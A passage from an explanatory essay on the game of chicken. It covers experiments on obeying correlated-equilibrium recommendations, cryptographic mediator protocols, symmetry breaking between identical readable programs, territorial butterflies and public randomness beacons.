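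The second row looks more like equal thirds because it adds together pairs that behaved differently. Many pairs yielded together most of the time, and the payoffs of the rest were widely scattered. With high information, many pairs also reached mutual yielding, which Friedman and colleagues call collusion. Mutual yielding is not a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, but people who will meet again next round have a reason not to dare.

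Without a signal, in one version of the experiment, one player came to exploit the other in most pairs. In the other three versions, many pairs did better than any correlated equilibrium allows, and the remaining pairs followed no common pattern. Later experiments address the separate question of whether pairs take turns on their own.

### Why people disobey

Some participants may not see why they should obey. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) tested people's understanding by making them the mediator. Participants chose the probabilities for a recommendation scheme, and robot players obeyed only if obeying maximised their expected payoff. A participant earned nothing unless the robots obeyed every recommendation. If they did, the participant's earnings rose with the payoff of the worse-off robot. Participants had five attempts at each game.

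In the two versions of chicken, 93% and 96% of participants found a scheme that the robots obeyed, but only 18% and 30% found the best fair one. At first they recommended mutual yielding more often than the robots would accept. Later they overcorrected and, on the whole, recommended it less often than they could have. In battle of the sexes, 79% found the best scheme, which is a fair coin between two pure equilibria.

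The prisoner's dilemma was harder. Only 37% found the one scheme that the robots would obey there, which always tells both players to defect.

In chicken, at least, most people can, within a few tries, find recommendations that a self-interested player will follow. This makes it harder to blame disobedience in that game on confusion alone, although the designers had the advantage of knowing exactly how the robots would reason. Duffy, Lai and Lim found in 2017 that direct messages produced better coordination than indirect ones.

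Others may understand the scheme and resent the result. A fair coin gives both players the same chance, but after the toss one of them gets less. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied this in six versions of battle of the sexes. If the players coordinate, one gets a larger payoff M and the other a smaller payoff n. If they don't, both get 0. The game resembles chicken with no reward for mutual yielding, so it is closer to Game B than the games in the other experiments are.

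A fair coin decided which player the recommendations favoured. Favoured players nearly always obeyed. The others disobeyed more often when the gap between M and n was larger, and also when n was smaller, so that they lost less by disobeying. Some people were apparently willing to give up a small payoff so that the other player would get nothing as well.

Anbarcı and colleagues explain this with a model in which people subtract α points from their own payoff for every point by which they fall behind. A player told to accept the lower payoff n while the other gets M then values obeying at n − α(M − n) and disobeying at 0. Disobeying is better when α is above n/(M − n). This threshold is 7/6 with payoffs of 13 and 7, but only 1/12 with payoffs of 13 and 1.

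The loser of a coin toss in Game A or Game B gets 2 while the winner gets 7, so the threshold would be 2/5. Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed this way of modelling inequality, estimated that about 40% of people have an α above 1/2. If that carried over to chicken, at least 40% of losers would prefer a crash. That seems too high, because in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, where the threshold under the fair coin was 1/2, only 22% of the people told to yield dared, whatever their reason.

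A biased coin may be less of a problem than unequal payoffs. Anbarcı and colleagues report that Kurz and others varied the players' chances of being favoured and found little effect on obedience. They also quote Thomas Schelling's remark that the white line down the middle of a road could be a long way off centre before the disadvantaged side gained anything by ignoring it.

People may also be reluctant to commit to a scheme before they know what move it will recommend. Friedman and colleagues report that when Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta let participants choose between committing to a device and playing freely, only a small and declining fraction committed. However, the game was not chicken, and the device was a coarse correlated equilibrium, so people would not necessarily have followed its recommendations if they could decide after seeing each one.

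The remaining explanation is doubt about the other player. Cason and Sharma (2007) tested this in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, using a version of chicken where a crash paid each player 3 and mutual yielding paid each 39. If only one player yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. They privately recommended mutual yielding with probability 0.25 and each of the two outcomes where only one player yields with probability 0.375. Duffy and Feltovich report that people obeyed roughly 80% of the time when playing against other people. They earned well above what they would have by randomising independently, but less than with full obedience. Cason and Sharma put more weight on people's reluctance to follow certain recommendations.

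With these payoffs, a player told to Yield does better by daring if it has even a little doubt that the other will obey. When a player hears Yield, there is a 0.6 probability that the other has heard Dare. If the other is certain to obey, yielding and daring both have an average payoff of 21. If the other obeys only 80% of the time, whichever move it has heard, the average payoff is 22.8 for daring and 22.2 for yielding. Dare is much safer to follow. At the same 80% rate, a player who hears Dare averages 39 by daring and 33 by yielding.

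Cason and Sharma then replaced one of the players with a robot that always followed its recommendations, and people obeyed. With a robot opponent, participants didn't have to wonder what the opponent would do, but they also had no other person whose earnings they might envy or want to protect. To separate these effects, Cason and Sharma ran a control treatment in which the robot's earnings went to a human participant, and people still obeyed. They conclude that people disobey because they don't know what the other player expects, not because of social preferences.

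Duffy and Feltovich draw a less definite conclusion from the same experiment, that doubt, social preferences and mistakes all had some effect. The result is also hard to reconcile with Anbarcı and colleagues' model. In Cason and Sharma's game, a player told to yield earns the same by yielding or daring if the other obeys, so even a slight dislike of falling behind should have led people to dare. Perhaps it didn't because the person collecting the robot's earnings had made no choice, and people may mind less about falling behind someone who hasn't dared against them. Resentment and doubt can also reinforce each other, since a player told to dare has to consider whether the other will be too annoyed to yield.

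The robot treatments are still the best evidence that people obey when they are confident that the other side will. They also came closest, among these experiments, to having a player that can read its opponent's code. But the participants took the experimenter's word for how the robot would behave, and none of the experiments tested whether reading a program would make anyone equally confident. It is reasonable to infer that it could, at least for a program as simple as Cason and Sharma's robot, which obeyed regardless of its opponent. A program that reads its opponent before deciding whether to obey would be harder to predict.

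## Private recommendations between readable agents

An opponent that can read a program may become confident that the program will follow its recommendation, but may also learn what that recommendation is. This does no harm in Game B, because the best scheme is a public coin, whose result both sides see anyway. In Game A it threatens the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, which gives each player 5.25 by recommending mutual yielding half the time.

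1. To pay each player more than 4.5, a scheme must sometimes get both players to yield when neither knows that the other will.
2. A player that can read the other's memory sees the other's recommendation before it moves.
3. A player that knows the other is about to yield dares, because 7 beats 6.
4. So any scheme that relies on mutual yielding stops being an equilibrium, and only public coins are left.

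### Testing the argument

When exactly one player yields, their payoffs sum to 9, so equal payoffs above 4.5 require both to yield at the same time in some plays. Each player's information has to stay secret, even if the mediator speaks in public. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) studies a mediator that receives a private message from each player and then makes a public announcement. Each player acts on both the announcement and its own message, so the players can still have different information.

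The scheme breaks even if only one player can read the other's recommendation. Suppose player 1 is the reader. It dares whenever player 2 is told to yield, which happens 3/4 of the time, and otherwise yields. The scheme then works like a public coin weighted three to one in player 1's favour, so player 1 averages 5.75 and player 2 averages 3.25. Player 2 can't do better by disobeying, even if it knows about the reading. It would crash if it dared when told to yield, and it would get 6 instead of 7 if it yielded when told to dare.

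If both agents can read each other, both know when both have been told to yield. They are then back in ordinary chicken, with nothing to determine which of them should yield. If they both dare in those rounds, each averages only 2.25 overall.

*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) proved a more general result about a player that voluntarily shows the other everything it has seen. An agent with readable memory has no choice about this disclosure. Once player 1 knows player 2's signal, player 1's own signal gives it no further information about player 2's move. Player 2's signal is then in effect public, so the players can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

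Mixtures of Nash equilibria include independent randomising, which gives each player 4.67 in Game A. If opponents can also read random draws, independent randomising is ruled out too, leaving only shared coin flips between the two pure equilibria. A program might protect an independent draw by drawing only at the instant it moves. Recommendations are harder to protect because they must be correlated, so they have to exist before either player moves.

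Programs could also jointly draw recommended moves that stay encrypted, as the players do in Hubáček and Park's *Cryptographically Blinded Games*. If neither program held the key, reading the other's memory would reveal nothing useful. But something outside the two programs would have to decrypt the moves and carry them out.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a player will dare if it knows its opponent was told to swerve. This is correct for a player that chooses its move afresh, but a program follows the instructions its author wrote, and an opponent that can read its memory can also read those instructions.

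### What readable code reveals

Readable code alone does not break the scheme. Suppose each player's program receives a recommendation and then plays it. Reading the code shows a player that the other will obey, but not which move it will be told to play, which is what the obedience constraints assume. A player told to yield under the 5.25 scheme still expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, so it has no reason to dare. Readable code even helps, because one reason people disobey recommendations is doubt that the other player will obey.

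The recommendation does have to arrive while the programs are running, since a reader could work out one that was fixed in the code.

Kovařík and colleagues use another story about Alice and Bob to show why this difference can matter. If Bob cooperates with Alice, he has to put his profits into a password-protected account. If Alice can predict his exact choices, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to cooperate. If she can learn only the probabilities behind his choices, he can protect the account with a random password, and they can cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games, letting one player see the other's probabilities creates a better equilibrium, but letting that player see the actual draws does not.

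### Replacing the adviser with a cryptographic protocol

So far, a trusted mediator has drawn the recommendations. Two players can't replace the mediator just by talking, because each hears everything the other says. Talking therefore lets them reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria, where each player gets at most 4.67 in Game A if their payoffs are equal.

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin overcame this limit in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) by assuming that the players can't break encryption. Their protocol lets two players pick a random pair of moves from a list so that each learns only its own move. For Aumann's equal thirds, the list is (Dare, Yield), (Yield, Dare) and (Yield, Yield). Listing (Yield, Yield) twice instead gives the distribution with an average payoff of 5.25 per player.

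One player, the Preparer, holds a secret key for decrypting messages, and both players have a public key for encrypting them. The encryption is randomised, so two encryptions of the same move look different. Anyone can add a number to an encrypted number without decrypting it, and the result looks like a fresh encryption. In the following example, Yield is 0, Dare is 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0.

1. Permute and encrypt. The Preparer shuffles the pairs, say into (Yield, Yield), (Dare, Yield), (Yield, Dare). It encrypts all six moves separately and sends them to the other player, the Chooser, who can't tell which pair is which.
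2. Choose and blind. The Chooser picks a pair at random, say the second. It adds 0 to the Preparer's encrypted move, which leaves the move unchanged but stops the Preparer from recognising it. It adds a random number, say 1, to its own encrypted move. It then sends both back.
3. Decrypt. The Preparer decrypts its own move and finds Dare. The other number decrypts to 0 + 1 = 1, but the Preparer doesn't know what the Chooser added, so it can't work out the Chooser's move from this number. It sends the 1 to the Chooser.
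4. Unblind. The Chooser subtracts the 1 it added, gets 0, and learns that it should yield.

This works if both players follow the instructions. A dishonest Preparer could encrypt (Dare, Yield) three times and always get to dare. Dodis and colleagues prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The Preparer proves that it has encrypted a shuffled copy of the agreed list. The Chooser proves that its reply comes from one of the pairs, and the Preparer then proves that it decrypted the reply correctly.

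A faster version replaces the last proof with a simple check. The Preparer reveals the Chooser's half of every pair, in the shuffled order, with the random numbers it used to encrypt them. The Chooser encrypts its own move again with the same random number and checks that the result matches. The Chooser learns nothing more about the Preparer's move, because it already knew that its halves were two Yields and a Dare. If it has drawn a Yield, it can't tell which of the two it is. The whole protocol takes five messages.

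If agents can read each other's code, they may not need the proofs of honesty, as long as each is sure that the other is running the code it read. But the protocol would fail if the other agent could also read the Preparer's memory, which holds the secret key and the shuffled order. In Hubáček and colleagues' model, each program receives a random string that the other can't see, so its code can be public but part of its state has to stay private.

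Dodis and colleagues prove that for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, there is a protocol with the same payoffs. The protocol is a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. The definition has to allow negligible gains because a player might guess the key. Researchers are still revising this kind of definition. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) proposes one that is not sensitive to the size of the payoffs in very unlikely events. Some earlier versions had to limit the size of those payoffs.

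Private recommendations seem to need stronger cryptography than a public coin, for which one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough. Hubáček and colleagues study a version of chicken where each player gets 15 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, that player gets 6 and the other gets 21. Choosing among the three outcomes without a crash with equal probability gives each player 14 on average. They prove that any protocol achieving this could be turned into one for oblivious transfer, in which a sender transmits a bit that arrives half the time and doesn't learn whether it arrived. They conjecture that the same is true of all correlated equilibrium payoffs that mixtures of Nash equilibria can't reach.

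### Quitting midway

The Preparer learns its recommended move before the Chooser learns its own. If the Preparer is told to yield, it could stop the procedure at that point and hope for a better outcome. The Chooser would notice, but the two would still have to play chicken, and the Chooser would have no recommendation to follow.

In Dodis and colleagues' protocol, the Chooser responds to the other player quitting with the move that most limits the quitter's payoff. In chicken this move is Dare, which limits the quitter to at most 2. Under equal thirds, a player told to yield expects 4 from obeying, so quitting leaves that player worse off if the Chooser carries out the punishment.

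In other games, carrying out the punishment may hurt the punisher. Game theorists call a threat empty if the player making it would not want to carry it out. Suppose chicken had a third move that destroyed the road and made both players lose 10, whatever the other player did. This move would be the harshest punishment available, but once the other player had quit, the punisher would do better by yielding. A player that foresaw this would not be deterred from quitting. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and state that a stricter version of their result holds for "interesting" correlated equilibria.

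The usual way to exclude empty threats is to require that each player's plan be optimal after every possible sequence of messages. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, argue that this is too strict for cryptography because, for any sequence of messages, some program happens to have the right secret written into it and would do better than the protocol. They require only that no player could profit by deviating in the expectation that the other won't carry out its threat.

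Their own protocol covers mixtures of Nash equilibria. One player commits to hidden random bits, the other announces its own random bits, and the first then reveals its bits. The combined bits determine which Nash equilibrium they play. If one player quits, they play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player. The other player has no reason to back out of the punishment, since its move in that equilibrium is already a best response.

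The theorem requires a suitable commitment scheme. Fair coin flips must also be able to generate the exact probabilities in both the mixture and the equilibria it mixes, and no other mixture of the same Nash equilibria may give both players more. The fair coin meets these conditions on the mixture in both games, because every mixture of the two pure equilibria gives the players a total of 9. The paper's introduction describes the last condition more strictly, comparing the scheme with every mixture of Nash equilibria. The fair coin would fail that version in Game A, where independent randomising gives each player 4.67.

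A player that quits after losing the toss gets 2, the same as if it had yielded, assuming it yields after quitting. Gradwohl and colleagues consider the objection that a player that has broken off the protocol may not play its part in the punishment either. They reply that the quitter has no reason to dare against a player it expects to dare, because that player won't know the quitter's move in advance. This reply doesn't work for readable programs, because the other player can see that the quitter will dare.

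The 5.25 distribution is not a mixture of Nash equilibria, so this theorem doesn't cover it. For correlated equilibria in general, Hubáček and colleagues require that each player, whatever move it is told to make, expect at least as much from obeying as it would get in its worst Nash equilibrium. If oblivious transfer is possible, a protocol without empty threats can achieve a pair of payoffs exactly when some correlated equilibrium with those payoffs meets this condition.

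Hubáček and colleagues use Game A as their example of chicken, and it meets the condition. Under the 5.25 distribution, a player expects 7 after hearing Dare and 4.67 after hearing Yield, while its worst Nash equilibrium gives it 2. Every correlated equilibrium of Game A and Game B meets the condition, because a player who obeys never expects less than its security level, and in chicken the worst Nash equilibrium gives it exactly that. The threat to dare is also credible, since the punisher gets 7 if the quitter yields.

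Some games do not meet the condition. Hubáček and colleagues construct examples for every number of moves per player from four up, by adding one move for each player to a smaller game. In the only Nash equilibrium of the new game, both players use the added move. This gives each player less than the correlated equilibrium does on average, but more than the player can expect after its worst recommendation. A player that receives that recommendation would rather break off, and the other cannot credibly punish it.

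Making both players learn their moves at the same time doesn't help. *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk* describes a protocol that does this, using physical assumptions about how the players communicate. But a player disappointed with its move can wait until both have theirs and then reveal everything it has seen, so again only mixtures of Nash equilibria remain. In chicken, though, a player told to yield has little reason to reveal what it has seen, because the other could respond by daring.

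### Plain talk with more players

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can replace the adviser by talking to each other, even if their computing power is unlimited. They draw a joint recommendation so that each learns only its own part. Chicken has two drivers, so it needs at least two helpers, who pass messages so that neither driver learns the other's move. The helpers must keep these messages secret, so readable memory would cause the same problem here.

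Later work made these schemes more stable. Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) show that four players are enough to achieve essentially every correlated equilibrium, even if each player's plan must remain optimal throughout the conversation. Gerardi had proved a similar result for five or more players. Ben-Porath showed that three players can approximate many correlated equilibria, provided each player gets more than in its worst Nash equilibrium.

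Bárány's method works only when every probability is rational. Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, extends it to irrational probabilities such as √2/4, using at least five players. Three of them write the distribution as a mixture of distributions with rational probabilities, and give each of these a set of intervals between 0 and 1 whose total length equals its weight in the mixture. All the players contribute to a random number between 0 and 1, which only the other two learn. These two then pass on encrypted recommendations from the distribution one of whose intervals contains the number.

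Wang calls the method practical, but it requires players to choose and send arbitrary real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. In any case, the best symmetric schemes for Games A and B use only the probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

### Mutual yielding without secrets

Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, observe that privacy is a goal in cryptography but only a means in game theory. In Game A, privacy is a means of making mutual yielding stable, but the text-comparing programs can do this without secrets. They earn 6 each, more than any correlated equilibrium gives them. Because they use no recommendations or random bits, a reader of their memory finds nothing to exploit.

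Here a program can detect that its opponent is about to yield and still yield itself, because the opponent would dare against any program other than this one. That threat stays credible during play because a submitted program can't change its response.

The same approach could protect private recommendations. A program could obey its recommendation only if the other program's code never reads the memory it has access to. But this would be of little use in Game A, where the same kind of condition can secure a payoff of 6 each instead of 5.25.

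Any agent with readable state also has readable code, so agents that can't keep recommendations private may be able to use conditional programs instead. This won't work if they can't recognise each other's code as cooperative, or if they can change their own code after reading the opponent's. If conditional programs fail and the agents' random draws are readable too, the best equal payoff they can get in Game A is 4.5, from a fair coin.

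## Telling two identical programs apart

A fair coin can decide who yields only if each player knows which player it is. Drivers at a traffic light know this from their positions, because the light shows a different colour to each road. Two copies of the same program may have no such difference between them.

### Why copies make the same move

Two players may submit the same deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. Each copy then receives the same input, the program's own source code, so both make the same move. They either both dare and crash or both yield. In Game A this need not lower their payoffs, but in Game B they get at most 3 each.

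More sophisticated code doesn't change this. If one copy predicts that the other will yield and therefore dares, the other copy makes the same prediction and dares too.

A shared coin doesn't help either, because both copies receive it as input. If the program dares on heads, both copies dare on heads. The instruction "player 1 dares on heads" would work, but a copy can follow it only if its input identifies it as player 1 or player 2. A longer random sequence also fails, since both copies receive the same bits.

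The schemes in earlier sections all rely on such a difference. Correlated equilibrium is defined for numbered players, a mediator sends each recommendation to a particular player, and the cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator has one Preparer and one Chooser.

Computer scientists call the corresponding problem leader election. The processors in a network must select exactly one of themselves as leader, and each must determine whether it is the leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program does this for identical processors in rings of every size. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her argument for a ring of four. Processors opposite each other are always in the same state, so if one becomes the leader, the other does too.

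Lecture notes titled *Leader Election* give a short proof for rings in which all processors work in step. The processors start in the same state, so they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, which leaves them in the same state again. For the same reason, two copies can't solve the problem by talking, because each would receive the message it had just sent. In practice one message might arrive before the other, and the copies could use that difference, but a program that relies on it fails whenever the messages arrive at the same time.

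### Drawing until the results differ

Itai and Rodeh solve this by giving each processor its own random number generator. With two processors, each becomes a candidate for leader with probability 1/2. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. Otherwise, they try again.

Each try succeeds with probability 1/2, so the expected number of tries N satisfies N = 1 + N/2, which gives N = 2. The chance that the processors are still tied after ten tries is 1 in 1,024. Even in a very large ring, the expected number of rounds is only about 2.44. No number of tries guarantees success, so a program must either have a small chance of failing or be allowed, in principle, to run forever.

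The draws have to be independent. Many programs produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value, so two copies with the same starting value would draw the same numbers every time.

The copies also have to compare their draws before they move. If each copy only uses its own draw to randomise its move, they average at most 3.375 each in Game B, as calculated earlier. If instead the copy with the higher draw dares and the other swerves, they average 4.5 each. Readable memory helps because each copy can look up the other's draw without waiting for a message.

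In a repeated game, the moves can serve as the draws, since the two players can be told apart after the first round in which only one of them dares. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players with identical preferences who use such precedents to coordinate. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objects that the players also need a rule for interpreting the difference. "The higher number dares" works as well as "the lower number dares", so players who haven't agreed on one of them face the original problem again. Identical programs avoid this objection because both copies contain the same rule. Programs by different authors already differ in their text, but they may not share a rule.

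Itai and Rodeh also assume that every processor follows the program. In chicken, each side wants to be the one that dares, so if the side with the higher number dares, each wants to report a high number. Bhaskar cites work by Farrell in which players talk before the game in a language they both understand. The more their interests conflict, the less talking helps, and in hawk–dove it doesn't help at all.

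Abraham, Dolev and Halpern show in *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* that self-interested processors can hold an election in which each has an equal chance of winning and none gains by cheating. They assume that every processor would rather have some leader than none. In chicken, whether that assumption holds depends on what happens if the election fails. A loser that yields gets 2, which is better than a crash. But if the programs randomise independently after a failed election, the loser can expect 2.33 in Game B and 4.67 in Game A, so it would rather spoil the election.

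### Labels that don't affect the payoffs

The other way to tell two players apart is to use a difference that already exists, such as their player numbers or which of two animals arrived first. The biologist John Maynard Smith called such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry if the players can recognise it but it does not affect their payoffs or their chances in a fight.

Maynard Smith and Parker showed in 1976 that the difference between owner and intruder could settle contests over territory. Under the rule biologists call the bourgeois strategy, the owner dares and the intruder yields. Each side does best by following the rule if it expects the other to follow it, as at a traffic light.

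Models usually assume that each animal is the owner in half of its contests, as *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* does. Ownership then works like a fair coin, and when all the animals follow the rule, each averages 4.5. Among rule-followers, an animal that always dares gets 7 as owner and 0 as intruder, averaging 3.5. One that always yields averages 4 in Game A and 2.5 in Game B. So neither alternative can spread once the rule is common.

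The reverse rule, under which the owner yields and the intruder dares, is just as stable in this model. But *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes it as almost nonexistent in nature, and the symmetric model can't explain why. One explanation is that real owners differ from intruders in ways that affect the contest, such as valuing the territory more, which would mean that ownership isn't an uncorrelated asymmetry.

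### The speckled wood butterfly

Nick Davies's 1978 study of speckled wood butterflies provides the best-known evidence for the ownership rule. He discussed it again in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, an interview by Sridhar (2018). Males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and watch for females. When another male arrives, the two briefly fly in a spiral, and the intruder leaves within seconds.

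Davies caught owners in a net, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and then released the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two. To check that captivity hadn't weakened the owners, Davies also released some into empty patches, and they quickly took possession again. In five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two males met after both had settled there, they fought much harder than usual.

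Later studies cast doubt on the idea that an arbitrary label settles this contest. Some researchers suggested that the newcomer won because it had warmed up in the sun while the owner cooled down in the net. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations and rejected both the label and the temperature explanations. They suggest instead that more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, cite field observations that directly contradict Davies's result: when an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the first male usually won the patch back.

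In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) put pairs of males into a large cage with one big patch of sunlight. Neither weight nor age predicted which male took the patch, but once one had established dominance, the other never displaced it. That would fit either an ownership rule or Kemp and Wiklund's explanation. The patch's owner was more likely to mate, doing so in 82 of 127 trials. A later study, *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, found that more active males were more likely to win.

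Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept the arbitrary rule. He now thinks the intruders gave up because patches were plentiful and another would soon be free, so a long fight wasn't worth it.

There is therefore little evidence that animals settle contests by a purely arbitrary label. This doesn't affect the argument that such a rule would be stable if both sides followed it. A game can also give programs labels that are arbitrary by design, such as player numbers.

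### Combining a label with a coin

The ownership rule is fair on average only if the players swap roles often enough. If the same program is always player 1, and the rule is that player 1 dares, that program gets 7 and the other gets 2 every time. The rule is stable, but player 1 exploits player 2 just as an always-dare program would.

A coin removes this unfairness. On heads, player 1 dares and player 2 yields, and on tails they do the reverse. Each program uses its label to tell which instruction applies to it. Each player averages 4.5, whichever label it has. The table shows what two copies of a program can achieve in Game B.

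| What the copies have | Best result in Game B |
|---|---|
| Identical inputs, with or without a shared coin | 3 each |
| Private draws that they can't compare | 3.375 each |
| A label only | 7 and 2, or 3 each |
| A label and a fair shared coin | 4.5 each |
| Private draws that they compare until they differ | 4.5 each |

Yifrach and Mansour (2018), in *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks*, show that fair leader election and fair coin tossing are equivalent problems. With two labelled players, a coin toss can pick the leader, and the leader's label can serve as the result of a coin toss. Without labels, a coin toss can't pick the leader, because it does nothing to distinguish the two copies.

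Both programs also have to interpret the coin the same way. Suppose player 1's program takes heads to mean that player 1 dares, and player 2's takes it to mean that player 2 dares. Then they crash on heads and both yield on tails. In Game B each averages 1.5, below the security level.

### Labels that a side can choose or fake

A label prevents crashes only if both sides agree on who has it. When Davies slipped a second butterfly into an occupied patch, the two fought because each was already in possession. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, found something similar in birds. He removed pairs from their territories and released them after replacement pairs had moved in. The contests that followed lasted longer than ordinary ones between residents and intruders and were more likely to involve physical fights.

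The same trouble could arise if programs can choose their own labels. Suppose two programs with different texts both treat the one that comes first alphabetically as player 1. Nobody then has to assign numbers, but an author can move a program up the order by adding a line at the top. If player 1 always dares, being first is worth 5 more per round than being second, so both authors will try to get their program first.

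If a fair coin decides which label dares, being player 1 gives no advantage, so the programmers have no reason to compete for it. But the labels have to be final before the toss. If only one side can still switch after seeing the result, it takes the winning label and gets 7 every time. If both sides can switch, both claim that label and crash.

The same method makes it pointless to lie about private draws. The copy that reports the higher number becomes player 1, and a separate coin then decides whether player 1 dares. A copy that reports a falsely high number gains only the label "player 1", as long as it can't also bias the coin.

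When more than two programs compete, a side can also pretend to be several participants. Afek, Mansour and colleagues study this in *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (2019), for agents that each want to be elected leader. An agent that enters a fair election under two names gets two chances to win instead of one. But if the number of names exceeds the largest number of participants the others think possible, they detect the fraud and the election fails.

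Suppose the agents know only that there are 10 or 11 of them, with equal probability. An honest agent wins about 9.5% of the time. An agent with one extra name wins 2 times in 11 if there are 10 agents. If there are 11, the others catch it and it never wins, so it wins 9.1% of the time overall. If 10, 11 and 12 agents are equally likely, an honest agent wins 9.1% of the time and an agent with one extra name wins 11.6%.

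Afek and colleagues prove that when all group sizes in a range are equally likely, leader election has an equilibrium only if the range contains at most two sizes. They find that a shared coin flip is less vulnerable to one program posing as several, and under the same assumption has an equilibrium however wide the range is. Two programs that know there are only two of them don't face this problem, because a third name would expose the fraud.

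## Producing a coin that neither side can bias

Two programs that know which of them is player 1 can each average 4.5 by following a fair coin. This works only if both programs read the same value, neither author can predict it while still choosing a program, and neither side can bias it.

Suppose the two readings differ 1% of the time, and the programs are then as likely to crash as to both yield. In Game B, each side averages 1.5 instead of 4.5 in those rounds, an average loss of 0.03 per round overall. In Game A the loss is 0.015, because each side gets 6 when both yield.

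A program may also detect that it has missed the coin. Its opponent then dares half the time, so in Game B the program averages 3.5 by daring and 2.5 by yielding. Daring is better for the program but much worse for the opponent, which averages 1 instead of 5. A program doesn't benefit from misreading the coin on purpose, because a loser that acts as if it had won causes a crash. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two cars that do benefit from misreading a shared signal, but that signal recommends moves that are not an equilibrium.

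Prediction matters because an author that knows the result in advance can choose to join the scheme only when it would win. When it would lose, it can submit a program that the other side won't recognise. If the two programs then randomise independently, its expected payoff is higher than the loser's payoff of 2, as when it spoils a leader election.

Biasing the coin transfers payoff from one player to the other. If player 1 wins the toss with probability 1/2 + b, player 1 averages 4.5 + 5b per round and player 2 averages 4.5 − 5b, so each percentage point of bias shifts 0.05 per round.

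### Public beacons

The programs could take their coin from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It numbers, time-stamps and signs each value, and includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes unpredictably if the text does. If NIST changed an old value, the hashes after it would no longer match.

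The chain of hashes protects values after publication, but the operator could still look at a value before publishing it. The design in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* combines at least two random number generators for each value, which protects against one faulty generator but not against a dishonest operator. It also lets several beacons commit to their random numbers in advance and then combine them. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* argues for involving several organisations because an attacker has to take over only one party to tamper with a single-operator beacon.

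The League of Entropy is a group of organisations that jointly run a beacon called drand. drand (2023) reported 23 nodes, and its faster network, quicknet, publishes a value every three seconds. The nodes use a threshold signature, which *Beyond Leaderless*, a 2026 paper, sets out step by step:

1. Each node holds one share of a secret signing key.
2. For each round, every node signs the round's label with its share. Anyone can check these partial signatures.
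3. Any sufficiently large set of partial signatures combines into the same full signature.
4. A hash of the full signature is the random value. Anyone can check the signature with the network's public key.

Each round has only one valid signature, so the nodes can't try several and publish the one they like. According to drand's documentation, a group with fewer shares than the threshold learns nothing about the secret key. According to Filecoin, a storage network that uses drand, an attacker who breaks the threshold assumption could stop the beacon permanently but could not otherwise bias the values. However, a group with enough shares could compute future values early, which is enough to cheat in chicken.

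*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a beacon that generates random numbers by measuring pairs of entangled photons at two stations about 110 metres apart. The measurements happen too quickly for a signal to travel between the stations, and their correlations show that nobody could have known the outcomes beforehand. NIST runs the experiment, the University of Colorado processes the data, and drand supplies a random number for the final step. The parties record their steps in hash chains that refer to one another, so none can change its own record without being detected.

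In its first 40 days the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, usually in three and a half to five and a half minutes. Users still have to trust that the recording devices are accurate and secure, and that the experimenters chose the measurement settings independently of the equipment. *Applications of Certified Randomness*, a 2025 paper, suggests having a network of verifiers sign the record, so users don't have to rely on one operator's honesty.

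Even a perfect beacon can produce disagreement if the programs read it at different moments. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, measured this with three servers reading quicknet. When the same request reached the servers over a spread of σ seconds, they used different rounds in a fraction σ/3 of trials. Two programs that read the latest value 0.06 seconds apart would therefore get different rounds 2% of the time and opposite bits 1% of the time. That 1% disagreement rate produces a loss of 0.03 in Game B.

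The remedy was to fix the round in advance. Each request names the current round, and every server uses the value from two rounds later or rejects the request if it arrives too late. In 630 trials, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. Two programs can do the same by naming a round in their code, as long as that round's value appears after the deadline for submitting programs.

### A joint lottery

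Two sides that don't trust any outsider can produce the coin together. Each contributes a bit, and the coin is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The coin is fair if at least one side picks its bit at random.

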